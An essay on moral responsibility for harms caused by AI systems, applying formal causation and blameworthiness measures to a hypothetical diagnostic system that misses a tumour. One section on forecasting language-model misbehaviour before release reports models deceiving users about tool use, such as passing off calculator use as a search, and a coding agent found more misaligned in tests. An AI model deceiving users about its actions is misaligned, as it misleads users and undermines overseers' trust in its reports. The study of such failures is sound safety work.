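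At 6–5, any one of Mr B's voters could have changed the result by switching sides, so k = 0 and each has degree 1. At 11–0, five other people would have to switch before one voter's switch could change the result, so k = 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. At 1001–0, each would have degree 1/501. These degrees aren't shares of a fixed total, since the six voters in the close election each have degree 1, as do the release, the report and the acceptance in the tumour case.

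Suppose the clinic wants fewer false alarms, so it installs a second diagnostic system and orders a scan only if both systems report "refer". Let A₁ and A₂ be the two reports, and assume that both systems are in use and the clinician follows the rule. Then H = max(A₁, A₂), because a single "clear" is enough to prevent the scan. If both systems report "clear", changing one report would make no difference, since the other would still prevent the scan. But if we first change A₂ to 0, H depends on A₁. So k = 1, and each report has degree 1/2.

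If the clinic had ordered a scan whenever *either* system reported "refer", each report would have been decisive and had degree 1, even though the systems would have made the same mistakes. That is reasonable for a measure of how critical each report was, but it would be odd if a developer became half as blameworthy because her customer had adopted a riskier rule. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American tort law often works differently, in that one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another also caused the injury, and the victim may be able to recover full damages from either of them.

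Chockler and Halpern's 2004 measure uses the 2001 definition of cause, under which each "clear" report is a cause by itself. Under the modified definition, only the two reports together are a cause, and each is "part of a cause". *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (2020) adapts the measure to the modified definition. The adapted measure counts the variables we have to hold fixed as well as those we have to change. It still gives the two reports 1/2 each, but it gives the release in the remote clinic 1/2 instead of the 2004 measure's 1, because we had to hold J fixed.

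### Degree of blame

The degree of responsibility takes the facts as known. To allow for what an agent knew beforehand, Chockler and Halpern define a *degree of blame*, which is the expected degree of responsibility over an epistemic state. One lists the causal settings that the agent considers possible before acting, works out the action's degree of responsibility for the outcome in each, multiplies each by its probability and adds up the results:

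degree of blame = Σ Pr(M, u) × (degree of responsibility of X = x in M with X set to x, in context u)

In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets and the rest hold blanks, and no marksman knows which is which. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0. But if each marksman thinks every rifle is equally likely to hold the live bullets, all ten have degree of blame 1/10.

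Suppose again that the system misses one tumour in a hundred, and that the developer is sure the clinician will accept its report. Before release, she gives probability 0.01 to the setting where the system misses this patient's tumour, in which her release would have degree of responsibility 1. She gives 0.99 to the setting where it reports "refer", in which her release would have degree 0. Her degree of blame is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01. After the event, she knows that the system missed the tumour, so her degree of blame relative to that knowledge is 1.

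An agent's degree of blame depends on which epistemic state we use. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor whose patient dies from a drug's side effects. If the doctor had no idea that the drug was dangerous, his degree of blame is 0 relative to what he believed. But a lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented and that he should have checked the patient's blood pressure. Relative to the beliefs he *should* have had, his degree of blame is high. Different legal theories, they note, have appealed to the agent's actual beliefs, the beliefs the agent should have had, and the beliefs the agent had afterwards. The formula can be applied to any of these, but it doesn't determine which is the right one. Whether the doctor should have known is a large part of whether he is culpable, and somebody has to settle that before using the formula.

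Even with the right beliefs entered, "blame" here does not mean culpability. Chockler and Halpern say their definitions deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions. They write that President Truman was certainly in part responsible and to blame, in their sense, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But they add that judging him morally would also require asking what else he could have done and what would have followed. They also suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for "degree of responsibility."

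Degree of blame partly captures the epistemic condition. A child who pokes a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills his father has degree of responsibility 1, but probably degree of blame 0, because he didn't think it possible that the gun would kill anyone. Degree of blame doesn't capture the control condition, however. In the earlier example, somebody shoves John into the button that starts Mary's treadmill. If he sees the shove coming and knows exactly what the button does, his pressing it has degree of blame 1 for her broken arm, although he couldn't help it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness, which compares an action with its alternatives and their costs, is a later attempt to get closer to the moral notion.

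### The faulty valve

None of these numbers can establish culpability by itself, as the example of a steam boiler shows. The plant manager installs an automatic safety valve (R = 1). The valve sticks shut (A = 1). The operator leaves the venting to the valve (K = 1), although he would have vented the boiler by hand if the manager hadn't installed the valve. The boiler bursts (H = 1). The equations are the same as in the tumour case.

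The definitions of cause and degree of responsibility use only the equations and the context, which are identical in the two cases. So the valve's sticking is a cause of the explosion with degree 1, just as the system's wrong report is a cause of the untreated tumour with degree 1. But nobody thinks the valve deserves blame. A degree of 1 is therefore not enough to make something culpable, and the system's degree of 1 is no reason to think the system is culpable.

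Switching to degree of blame doesn't help, because the formula needs only an event and someone's probabilities, which need not belong to the thing whose variable we are scoring. If the manager is certain that a stuck valve would make the boiler burst, the valve's sticking has degree of blame 1 relative to her beliefs.

All of this is a legitimate use of the measure. Halpern's own example of a claim about actual causation is that a car's faulty brakes caused an accident. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the degree of responsibility to check how well a system tolerates faults, since nothing else makes up for the failure of a component with degree 1. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research on explanation, the structural approach defines the responsibility of events rather than of individuals or groups.

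Adding detail to the model would not by itself distinguish the two cases. We could add variables for the features the diagnostic system detected in the image and the weight it gave to each, and for the valve's spring and the pressure on it, but the definitions would apply to both sets in the same way. We could also add a variable for whether the system understood what a missed tumour means for a patient, which seems relevant to culpability. But our reason for adding it would come from a theory of culpability, and the definition would apply to it as to any other variable.

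Experimental evidence also suggests that the measure tracks how people assign responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* describes work by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people judged how responsible each member of a group was in a game of counting triangles. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted these judgements better than either a simple counterfactual model or a model based on how far off each player's count was. This suggests that criticality is part of what people mean by responsibility. But the people judged were all players doing the same task, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people would resent a valve with the same score.

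The comparison doesn't prove that the learning system is blameless, because a culpable agent could have the same score as a valve. The developer's release of the system also has degree 1, and if she was reckless, she is culpable for reasons other than that score. By the test proposed in the previous section, calling the system or the developer culpable because of the score alone would relabel the gap without closing it.

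### Candidates and excuses

A causal verdict is still useful because it narrows the list of people who might be culpable. Anyone whose action has degree 0 can be ruled out for this outcome, though they may be to blame for something else, such as taking a reckless risk that caused no harm. Kacianka and Pretschner (2021), in *Designing Accountable Systems*, call causality a prerequisite for accountability and use causal models to work out what data a system must log so that investigators can identify the cause of an accident.

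In an example from Halpern, two companies pollute a river and kill the fish. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant and company B dumps 60. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, both companies are causes. If it takes 80, only A is a cause under the modified definition, since B's 60 kilograms were neither needed nor enough. If it takes 50, each company can truthfully say that the fish would have died even without its pollution. The modified definition then counts the two companies together as the cause, so neither can avoid causal responsibility by pointing to the other.

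The developer might also argue that the harm would have happened anyway, because the clinician would have missed the tumour without the machine. In the original tumour case this is false, because setting R to 0 leads to a scan, and an investigator could check that equation against what the clinician did before she had the machine. In the remote clinic the claim is true, but the release is still a cause of the harm, so the claim does not clear the developer of causal responsibility. She may have better excuses, such as that she tested the system carefully, but those concern her culpability and not causation.

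### Rival definitions of cause

The tumour case is easy because it involves a but-for cause, and Halpern proves that all three versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition count any but-for cause as a cause. Definitions of causation disagree in harder cases.

The main rival is the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, which defines a cause as a *necessary element of a sufficient set*. Beckers's *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) translates it into structural equations. Roughly, a set of actual facts is sufficient for an outcome if it guarantees the outcome whatever values the other variables take. A fact is a direct cause if it belongs to such a set and the rest of the set would not be sufficient. A fact connected to the outcome by a chain of direct causes is also a cause. When both diagnostic systems report "clear", each report is sufficient to block the scan, so each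 is a cause by itself and not just part of one.

The NESS test also gives strange results. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) imagines two assassins. The first one's bullet would kill the victim and knock them out of the path of the second one's bullet, but the first assassin doesn't shoot, so the second bullet hits. By the NESS test, the first assassin's failure to shoot is a cause of the death because it let the second bullet hit. Beckers's CNESS definition therefore adds a counterfactual condition. X = x must still be a NESS cause of the outcome along some path of variables, but X must also have another possible value that would not have been a NESS cause of the outcome along that path or any part of it. Shooting would have been a NESS cause of the death along part of the same path, so not shooting no longer counts as a cause.

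Beckers rejects the modified Halpern-Pearl definition because of an example he adapts from Halpern and Pearl. A prisoner dies if a loader loads a gun and a shooter fires it, or if a third man fires his own gun. The loader loads the gun, the shooter doesn't fire, and the third man kills the prisoner. The loading seems to have nothing to do with the death, and under the modified definition it is not part of a cause. Beckers then changes the example so that the third man fires only if the shooter doesn't. The loaded gun still goes unused. But if the loader had not loaded it and the shooter had pulled the trigger, the third man would not have fired and the prisoner would have lived. Neither change alone would have saved him, so the loading and the shooter's restraint together meet AC1 to AC3, and the loading is part of a cause. Under NESS and CNESS it is not, because the loading could belong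 to a sufficient set only along with the shooter's firing, which never happened.

Suppose, in a clinical version of the example, that a supplier delivers faulty weights for a diagnostic system, but the clinic leaves that system switched off and uses a competitor's, which misses a tumour. The modified definition counts the faulty weights as part of a cause of the untreated tumour, with degree of responsibility 1/2, whereas Beckers's definition gives them no causal role.

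Halpern could reply that part of a cause is not itself a cause. But he also says that what we ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes. Without that concession, neither of the two systems that reported "clear" would on its own be a cause of the missed scan. A better reply is to add a variable for the mechanism, as he often does with counterexamples. Let F be 1 if the loader's gun fires a bullet. If F is held at its actual value of 0, the prisoner survives when the shooter pulls the trigger, because the third man then holds his fire. The shooter's restraint is now a cause by itself, so AC3 excludes the loading from the cause. The same step would reduce the supplier's responsibility from 1/2 to 0.

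This rescues the definition in that case, but the verdict now depends on whether the modeller included F. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that two closely related models can give opposite verdicts and that there may be no right model. He considers this a strength, because it makes people argue about which model better describes the world, as they already do in court. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, also concluded that equations alone are not enough, and added assumptions about what normally happens. He knows of no convincing way to prove which definition is right, and thinks the best one can do is show that a definition is useful. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let readers substitute another counterfactual definition of cause for theirs. An investigator who tells the supplier that its unused weights helped cause the harm would therefore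 have to defend her choice of definition and variables as well as her evidence.

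## Blaming the designers: what they could have known

A careful developer and a reckless one would both have caused the tumour to go untreated, with the same degree of responsibility. If only the reckless one deserves blame, it must be because of what she could have expected, what else she could have done, and how much she would have had to give up to do it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner combine these three factors in their *degree of blameworthiness*.

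### The degree of blameworthiness

Like the degree of blame, the degree of blameworthiness depends on an epistemic state. Besides the probabilities of the causal settings, this now includes a utility for each way things might turn out. Take an action a, an alternative a′ and an outcome φ. To find how likely φ is if the agent does a, set her action to a in every causal setting and add up the probabilities of the settings in which φ then comes about. Do the same for a′ and subtract. The result is the rise in probability, δ:

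δ = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′))

The "max" keeps δ from falling below 0, so an agent who chose the safer action scores 0 rather than a negative number.

A large δ is not enough for blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob did nothing, and Tom died. Here δ is 1, but few people would blame Bob. They therefore multiply δ by a factor that shrinks as the alternative becomes more costly than what the agent did:

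degree of blameworthiness relative to a′ = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

In this formula, c(a) is the expected cost of a, measured in utility, and can include effort, time, danger or distress. The agent's degree of blameworthiness for φ is the highest value the formula gives for any alternative.

Whoever applies the formula chooses N, which must be larger than the cost of any available action. N determines how much the extra cost of an alternative reduces blame. If the alternative would have cost 5 more, blame is multiplied by 0.995 when N is 1,000, but by 1/6 when N is 6. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the size of the reduction somewhat subjective and expect N to vary with the situation. N should probably depend on how bad the outcome is, since nothing else in the formula does. If the probabilities and costs are the same, a death and a lost parcel get the same score unless N differs.

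In the tumour case, suppose N is 10 and holding the system costs the developer 5 more than releasing it. The factor is then (10 − 5)/10 = 0.5. The original model assumed that the clinician would order a scan if the developer held the system, and that the scan would find the tumour, but the developer cannot be certain of either before the release. Suppose she puts the probability that a patient's tumour goes untreated at 0.010 if she releases the system and 0.008 if she holds it. Then δ is 0.002 and her degree of blameworthiness is 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001.

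Only alternatives that make the outcome in question less likely can raise the score. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, six people will die if an agent does nothing. If he pulls a lever, five die anyway and the sixth dies with probability 0.2. If he doesn't pull it, he is not blameworthy for the five deaths, but δ for the sixth death is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Similarly, the developer is not blameworthy for a tumour that would have gone untreated whatever she did.

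Comparing an action with its alternatives also captures part of the control condition, which the degree of blame left out. When somebody shoves John into the treadmill button, he has no alternative to pressing it, so there is no rise in probability to blame him for. This works only if the modeller lists just the options John really had. Similarly, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that whether someone with a gun to his head intends what he does depends on whether the model counts sacrificing his life as an option.

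### Whose probabilities to use

Suppose that, before the release, a journal had published a warning that systems like this one often miss a type of tumour common in the region. After reading it, the developer would have put the probability of an untreated tumour at 0.10 if she released the system and 0.01 if she held it back. After the event, we know that the tumour went untreated and that a scan would have found it, so the probabilities become 1 and 0.

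| Source of the probabilities | Release | Hold | δ | Degree of blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own estimate | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| The estimate the warning should have given her | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| Hindsight | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The degree in the last row is 500 times the degree in the first, although the developer does the same thing in every row.

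Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not think the agent's own estimate is always the right one. A man who has drunk several bottles of beer may honestly think he is unlikely to have an accident, and then run over a pedestrian. A doctor much like Chockler and Halpern's may honestly think a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the warnings. In both cases they reject the agent's estimate and conclude that we can "plug in whatever probability distribution we consider most appropriate". They add that the probabilities should describe the situation before the agent acts, which excludes hindsight. But the choice between the first two rows still depends on whether the developer was negligent in not reading the journal. As with the degree of blame, the formula cannot settle that, so the figure of 0.045 reflects a judgement of negligence and is not evidence for it.

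The driver and the doctor also go wrong in different ways. Simons's *Dimensions of Negligence in Criminal and Tort Law* distinguishes *conduct negligence*, the unreasonable creation of a risk, from *cognitive negligence*, an unreasonable failure to be aware of one. The doctor's fault is cognitive, since prescribing the drug would have been fine if it had been as safe as he thought. The driver's fault lies mainly in his conduct. We can judge what the doctor should have believed from a document, and what the driver should have believed by asking what a sober person would have believed. The developer of a new kind of system may have no such reference point. A reasonable estimate of the risk then has to come from tests she could have run, and people will disagree about how much testing it was fair to expect. Courts face a similar difficulty. Johnson's *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing* reports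 that they routinely make the lawfulness of conduct depend partly on the objective probability of harm, while most criminal law theorists think the required objective probabilities do not exist.

Relying on the developer's own estimate would reward ignorance. A developer who never tested her system could believe it was safe, and would get a lower blame score than a competitor who tested hers, found a problem and released it anyway. In *Confounding Complexity of Machine Action*, Sætra warns that excusing designers for unpredictability creates a moral hazard, because they could then gain by making their machines less predictable or by taking more risks at other people's expense. Using the estimate the developer should have had removes this advantage, provided that it reflects the tests she should have run as well as the results she had.

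Costs raise the same problem as probabilities. The definition takes them from the agent's own utility function, so a developer who cares intensely about beating a competitor finds delay more costly and counts as less blameworthy. If holding the system cost her 9 more instead of 5, the factor would be 0.1, and her degree in the second row would fall from 0.045 to 0.009. Greed is no excuse, so we would have to replace her costs with those a reasonable person would count, which takes another moral judgement.

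The result also depends on which alternatives the modeller considers. Suppose the developer could have released the system with an instruction to scan every patient at risk of the tumour mentioned in the warning, at an extra cost of 1, and that this would have reduced the probability from 0.10 to 0.04. Her degree of blameworthiness relative to this option is 0.06 × 0.9 = 0.054, which replaces the earlier 0.045 because it is higher. An investigator who overlooked the option would underestimate her blameworthiness.

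### When nobody could have known

Premise 2 of the argument for the gap is that the people who made and used the machine could not have foreseen the harmful act. Suppose this is true in a strong sense, so that even the best tests would have given the developer no reason to think that releasing the system was riskier than holding it. Then δ is about 0 on any estimate she could reasonably have had, and her degree of blameworthiness is also about 0. This result matches Matthias's view that the developer is not to blame. Her score would be high only if δ were estimated with hindsight, which would mean blaming her for not knowing what nobody could have known.

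But a score near 0 does not show that nobody is culpable, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's drunk driver is plainly culpable and also gets one. Most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone. If driving himself instead of letting a sober friend drive raised the probability of hitting a pedestrian from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, then δ is 0.00009. Even with the right probabilities and no reduction for cost, his degree of blameworthiness for hitting someone would be about a tenth of the 0.001 that the developer gets on her own estimate.

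Comparing the two probabilities by their ratio instead of their difference might help. The driver made an accident ten times as likely, and so did the developer who ignored the warning, although by her own estimate she made the harm only 1.25 times as likely. But ratios can mislead too, because a rise from one chance in a trillion to ten in a trillion is also tenfold, yet too small to worry about.

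An agent can also have a high degree of blameworthiness despite having acted rightly. In the trolley problem, an agent diverts a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count the agent as "fully blameworthy" for the one death, although they note that most people think it reasonable to pull the lever. They point out that the agent intended to save the five, not to kill the one, and they define intention separately from blameworthiness. A degree of blameworthiness, even one near 0 or 1, therefore does not establish whether the agent is culpable.

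### Negligence and knowing risk

The standard reply to premise 2 is that designers can foresee that *some* harm will occur, even if they cannot foresee which. The developer could not have predicted this patient's wrong report, but a drunk driver cannot predict whom he will hit either, and nobody accepts that as an excuse. The driver did wrong by taking a risk without a good enough reason, and on this reply designers can be at fault in the same way.

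Criminal lawyers grade such cases by the defendant's state of mind. Simons (2014), in *Punishment and Blame for Culpable Indifference*, gives a common ranking, from most to least culpable:

1. *Purpose*: the person aims to cause the harm.
2. *Knowledge*: she believes that she will cause it, or very probably will.
3. *Recklessness*: she believes there is a substantial risk that she will cause it.
4. *Negligence*: she should be aware of a substantial risk.

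If the danger described in the journal's warning was substantial, a developer who read the warning and released the system anyway was at least reckless, and one who should have read it but didn't was negligent. Only a developer who could not reasonably have learned of the danger escapes blame under Premise 2.

The ranking gives an odd result for systems that many people use. Even a careful developer knows that a widely used diagnostic system will miss some tumours, which seems to place her in the second category, as more culpable than a reckless driver. But knowing that harm will occur does not make someone culpable if the risk was worth taking. An ambulance service that runs for long enough will almost certainly kill a pedestrian, and nobody thinks its managers are worse than reckless drivers.

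*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses a legal test for whether a risk taken by an AI developer was worth taking. Omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. On the developer's own estimate, delaying the system's release would spare about 20 patients in 10,000 an untreated tumour, and on the estimate from the warning, about 900. Even 20 untreated tumours might well outweigh the burden of a few months' delay, so she could be negligent on her own figures, although her degree of blameworthiness for any one patient is only 0.001.

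Krook accepts that foreseeability is hard to prove, but argues that developers, as experts, owe a higher standard of care. He also thinks they cannot claim to foresee a product's benefits but none of its harms. This seems right for the tumour case, since a company that advertises that its system finds 99 per cent of tumours has also told its customers that it misses 1 per cent.

*The risks of autonomous machines* goes further and denies that there are responsibility gaps. It argues that either nobody is to blame for a harm or the blame falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators, depending on whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. This account fits the missed tumour fairly well. It will not satisfy someone who thinks, as Da Silva does, that some harms robustly call for a culpable person even if nobody took an unacceptable risk.

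### What developers can now predict

How often premise 2 is true depends partly on the tests available, and these have improved since Matthias wrote. The most direct evidence comes from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026), which describes how OpenAI's researchers forecast the misbehaviour of new language models. They take conversations that users had with an older model, remove its last reply and have the new model write a replacement. Another model then checks the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The forecast for each kind is the proportion of replies that contain it. After the release, the researchers measure the same proportions in users' conversations with the new model and compare them with the forecasts.

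OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, among faults whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the method correctly predicted a rise or fall in 84 per cent of cases. On the subset where OpenAI could compare the method with its usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, the method was right 92 per cent of the time and the usual tests 54 per cent. The median error in the predicted frequency was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

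The method also has serious limits. GPT-5.4 was the only model for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before seeing the outcomes, and for that model the method was no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Its worst error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. The method is also likely to miss very rare faults, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not turn up in a million. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. These results come from OpenAI's evaluation of its own method on its own products.

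In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use small tests to forecast rare failures at a larger scale. A prompt that has always produced harmless answers may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one, so they measure that chance for each prompt instead of just recording whether a harmful answer occurred. They found that the highest of these chances grows in a regular way as the number of prompts increases, and they extrapolate from this pattern. When they used a test of 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method assumes that the test prompts resemble those in real use. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but such a forecast can still warn a developer of a danger she would otherwise have missed.

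The developers Matthias had in mind did not have these methods, which raise the standard for what a reasonable developer should know. A developer who could have run a forecast but chose not to can no longer claim that it was impossible to estimate how often a common failure would occur. Diagnostic software differs from a chatbot, but its developer could run a new version on stored slides from patients whose correct diagnoses were later established.

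The usefulness of such a forecast depends on how risky the alternative is. Suppose she forecasts that 0.010 of tumours will go untreated if she releases the system, and that her forecast could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the true figure is 0.0067, releasing the system is safer than holding it, which carries a risk of 0.008, and her degree of blameworthiness is 0. If the true figure is 0.015, δ is 0.007 and her degree is 0.0035. She therefore cannot tell from the forecast which decision is riskier. But she could easily detect a risk as large as the 0.10 in the journal's warning. Better testing therefore refutes premise 2 sooner for large differences in risk than for small ones.

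Even without a developer's private records, a court or regulator can sometimes roughly estimate what the developer should have known. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from the company's own recent data. The result may not hold for chatbots unlike those in the study.

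Test results can also become evidence against the company that produced them. *Operational Agency* (2026) expects a prudent developer to understand how her models fail and to act on what she learns from them. It adds that courts can use a company's internal safety reports and risk analyses to establish what the company knew or could have foreseen. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers publish their forecasts in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI has already disclosed that GPT-5.5, working as a coding agent in pre-release tests, was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. If users met the same behaviour, OpenAI would find it hard to claim that it was a complete surprise.

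Users may also lose the excuse that they could not have foreseen an error. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) discusses AI tools that invent material for legal documents. If the invented material is a calculable consequence of how the tool works and what the lawyer enters, it is a foreseeable risk, and the lawyer who signs the document has to answer for its content. However, unlike the clinician in the tumour case, who cannot judge the slide, a lawyer can look up the cases that a tool cites.

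### One patient or ten thousand

With better forecasts, the developer can predict how many tumours her system is likely to miss, but not which patients will have them. This distinction affects the degree of blameworthiness because the outcome φ can be any logical combination of events in the model, and the modeller chooses how to describe the harm.

Suppose clinics use the system on 10,000 patients with tumours, and the developer's own estimates of 0.010 and 0.008 apply to each patient independently. For each patient, δ is 0.002. For the outcome "more than 90 tumours go untreated", δ is much larger. If she releases the system, the expected number of untreated tumours is 100, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.010 × 0.990), or about 9.95. The normal approximation gives a probability of about 0.83 that the number exceeds 90. If she holds the system, the expected number is 80, the standard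 deviation is about 8.91, and the probability is about 0.12. So δ is about 0.71, and after multiplying by 0.5 for cost, her degree of blameworthiness is about 0.36. That is more than 300 times her degree for a single patient, although the evidence and the decision are the same.

The result is so high partly because the threshold of 90 lies halfway between the two expected numbers. Whatever the developer does, the probability that at least one tumour goes untreated is almost exactly 1, and the probability that more than 150 do is almost exactly 0, so δ is about 0 for both outcomes. A prosecutor could therefore make her look very blameworthy, or her lawyer could clear her, by choosing how to describe the outcome. The expected number of additional untreated tumours, 20, does not depend on a threshold, so it seems a fairer summary of what she did, though it is not a degree of blameworthiness.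 The figure of 0.71 also assumes that the cases are independent. If the system tended to miss many tumours at once, for instance because of a badly prepared batch of slides, the totals would vary more and δ would shrink.

Jones and colleagues call the chance of at least one failure the *aggregate risk*, as in the earlier calculation for 1,000 patients. Even tiny risks add up. If each prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the aggregate risk over a million prompts is about 63 per cent.

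The patient's family would find it strange to hear that the developer is considerably to blame for there being more than 90 untreated tumours, but hardly at all for the one that concerns them. By contrast, we blame the drunk driver for the death of the particular pedestrian he hit, because he took a risk without good reason and she died as a result.

The family can make the same complaint if the developer should have held back the system. She exposed the patient to an unjustified risk, and he suffered the harm that made the risk unjustified. The complaint combines a judgement about the risk with a finding that the release caused this harm. The degree of blameworthiness does not include that finding. It uses probabilities from before the act, so it would be the same if the system had found the tumour. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore treat causation as a separate ingredient of moral responsibility.

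In the tumour case we know, by stipulation, that a scan would have saved the patient, but real families often won't know this. If about 100 tumours go untreated and about 80 would have gone untreated without the system, most families will find it hard to show that the system's release made the difference in their case. Even if the developer was clearly negligent, families may be unable to show that she is culpable for their own loss.

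### Tracing blame to the decision to delegate

In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) tries to connect an individual harm to particular people even when they could not have foreseen it. She argues that using an autonomous system means delegating a decision to it. For example, when her boss asks her to arrange a meeting, the boss no longer controls how she chooses the room. Porter thinks this loss of control does not release the person who delegates from responsibility for the result, because losing some control is part of delegating.

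Under her *principal-proxy tracing principle*, what the system brings about is as attributable to the people who decided to delegate as if they had acted themselves. This holds whether or not they foresaw the harm. They include the user, the regulators who approve the system, and the developers who set limits on what it does. In the tumour case, they would be the clinician, any regulator who approved the system, and the developer.

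Porter recognises that setting something in motion is not enough to make someone responsible for the result. Someone who starts a cricket match is not responsible when the ball knocks out a fielder. She thinks delegation is different because the system takes a person's place with that person's authority.

She uses "attributable" to mean that these people are open to moral appraisal, whether or not they deserve blame. On her account, they deserve blame if they were negligent, if their risk assessment left out moral considerations such as how fairly the risk was distributed, or if the purpose of delegating did not justify the risk. In one of her examples, Jacinta takes her self-driving car to the supermarket, and it hits a child. If Jacinta used the car only for convenience, Porter's last condition seems to make her blameworthy even if she was not negligent. That is hard to accept, because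 people who drive themselves to the supermarket also endanger children for convenience, and we do not usually blame them for accidents they took proper care to avoid. Porter replies in effect that the risk is different in kind because it comes from a machine that Jacinta does not directly control. But if the car is safer than Jacinta's own driving, it is unclear why the child's parents should object to her using it.

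Porter also considers two people who delegate equally badly, only one of whom is unlucky enough to cause harm. Following Zimmerman, she says the unlucky one is blameworthy for more things, but not to a greater degree. This would explain how a negligent developer whose system missed a patient's tumour can owe something to the patient's family without being a worse person than an equally negligent developer whose system happened not to miss any.

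Porter gives diagnosing illness as an example of a purpose that can justify the risk. If the developer was not negligent, assessed the risk fairly and released the system for that purpose, the missed tumour is attributable to her but she does not deserve blame for it. Porter thinks pity or sympathy would be more fitting than anger. "Gaps in blame do not entail gaps in responsibility," Porter writes, and this is true in Porter's sense of responsibility. But Matthias and Sparrow are looking for someone who deserves blame, and in this case there is no one. By the test proposed earlier, tracing the harm to the developer's decision closes the gap only if something was wrong with that decision. If nothing was, the family may get an explanation from her, and perhaps compensation under a rule that does not require fault, but they would be mistaken to resent her.

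## Blaming the machine itself

If the patient's family have no grounds to resent the developer, they can hardly resent the clinician either, since she could not judge the slide. That leaves the diagnostic system, which reported "clear" and, unlike the developer, had an estimate of the risk for this patient. Premise 4 of the argument for the gap is that a machine cannot be culpable. We can apply the formal definitions to the system and ask whether the results give us reason to reject that premise.

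### Beckers's definition

Beckers wrote his definition of moral responsibility for AI systems. He wanted people to be able to apply it to a machine's decisions, and machines to be able to use it in making them, so he kept its demands on agency to a minimum. An agent who does a is morally responsible for an outcome O if two conditions hold:

- *Causal condition*: doing a caused O, according to his CNESS definition of causation.
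- *Epistemic condition*: by the agent's own estimate, some alternative a′ would have made O less likely, or would have left O equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it.

In symbols, the epistemic condition requires an a′ for which either Pr(O if a) > Pr(O if a′), or these probabilities are equal and Pr(a causes O) > Pr(a′ causes O). An agent that wants to be sure of avoiding responsibility should therefore minimise the probability of the outcome, and use the probability of causing it only to break ties.

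An earlier condition for responsibility, proposed by Braham and van Hees, depends only on whether the agent could have made itself less likely to cause the outcome. Beckers's counterexample is a bomb with two switches. An assassin thinks there is a 0.6 chance that his colleague will turn on switch 1, which is enough to set off the bomb. If the assassin turns on switch 2, the bomb is certain to explode, but because of the wiring, he causes the explosion only if the colleague does nothing, which has a probability of 0.4. Leaving switch 2 off activates an extra detonator if the colleague turns on switch 1, so not acting has a 0.6 chance of being a cause. Because turning on switch 2 makes the assassin less likely to cause the explosion, Braham and van Hees's condition would clear him even though he has made the explosion more likely, whereas Beckers's condition doesn't clear him.

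The tie-breaker deals with harms that will happen anyway. Each member of a ten-man firing squad can truthfully say that the prisoner would have died without his shot. If responsibility required raising the probability of death, nobody would be responsible, which Beckers thinks is unacceptable. Under his definition all ten are responsible, because each could have refused to fire. The same reasoning applies to the clinic with two diagnostic systems that orders a scan only if both report "refer". Suppose one system assigns probability 1 to a "clear" from the other. Its own "clear" then makes no difference to the risk, but it is still responsible for a missed tumour, because it could have avoided being a cause by reporting "refer".

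Beckers leaves the control condition off the list because he assumes that machines meet it. He notes that philosophers dispute the condition heavily because of its links to free will, and proposes a more mundane version for current AI systems, under which a system controls any action that results from "the correct operation of its program".

This assumption separates working machines from broken ones. The steam boiler valve that stuck shut would not meet it, because the valve was not operating correctly. But a valve that opens at exactly the pressure its maker chose would meet it, and so would a thermostat. A program that misses a tumour usually meets it too, because it processed the image as its weights prescribe. The system therefore counts as controlling the errors that its makers say nobody controlled. The assumption does not address whether this is the right *kind* of control for blame,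 which is the question at issue in premise 4.

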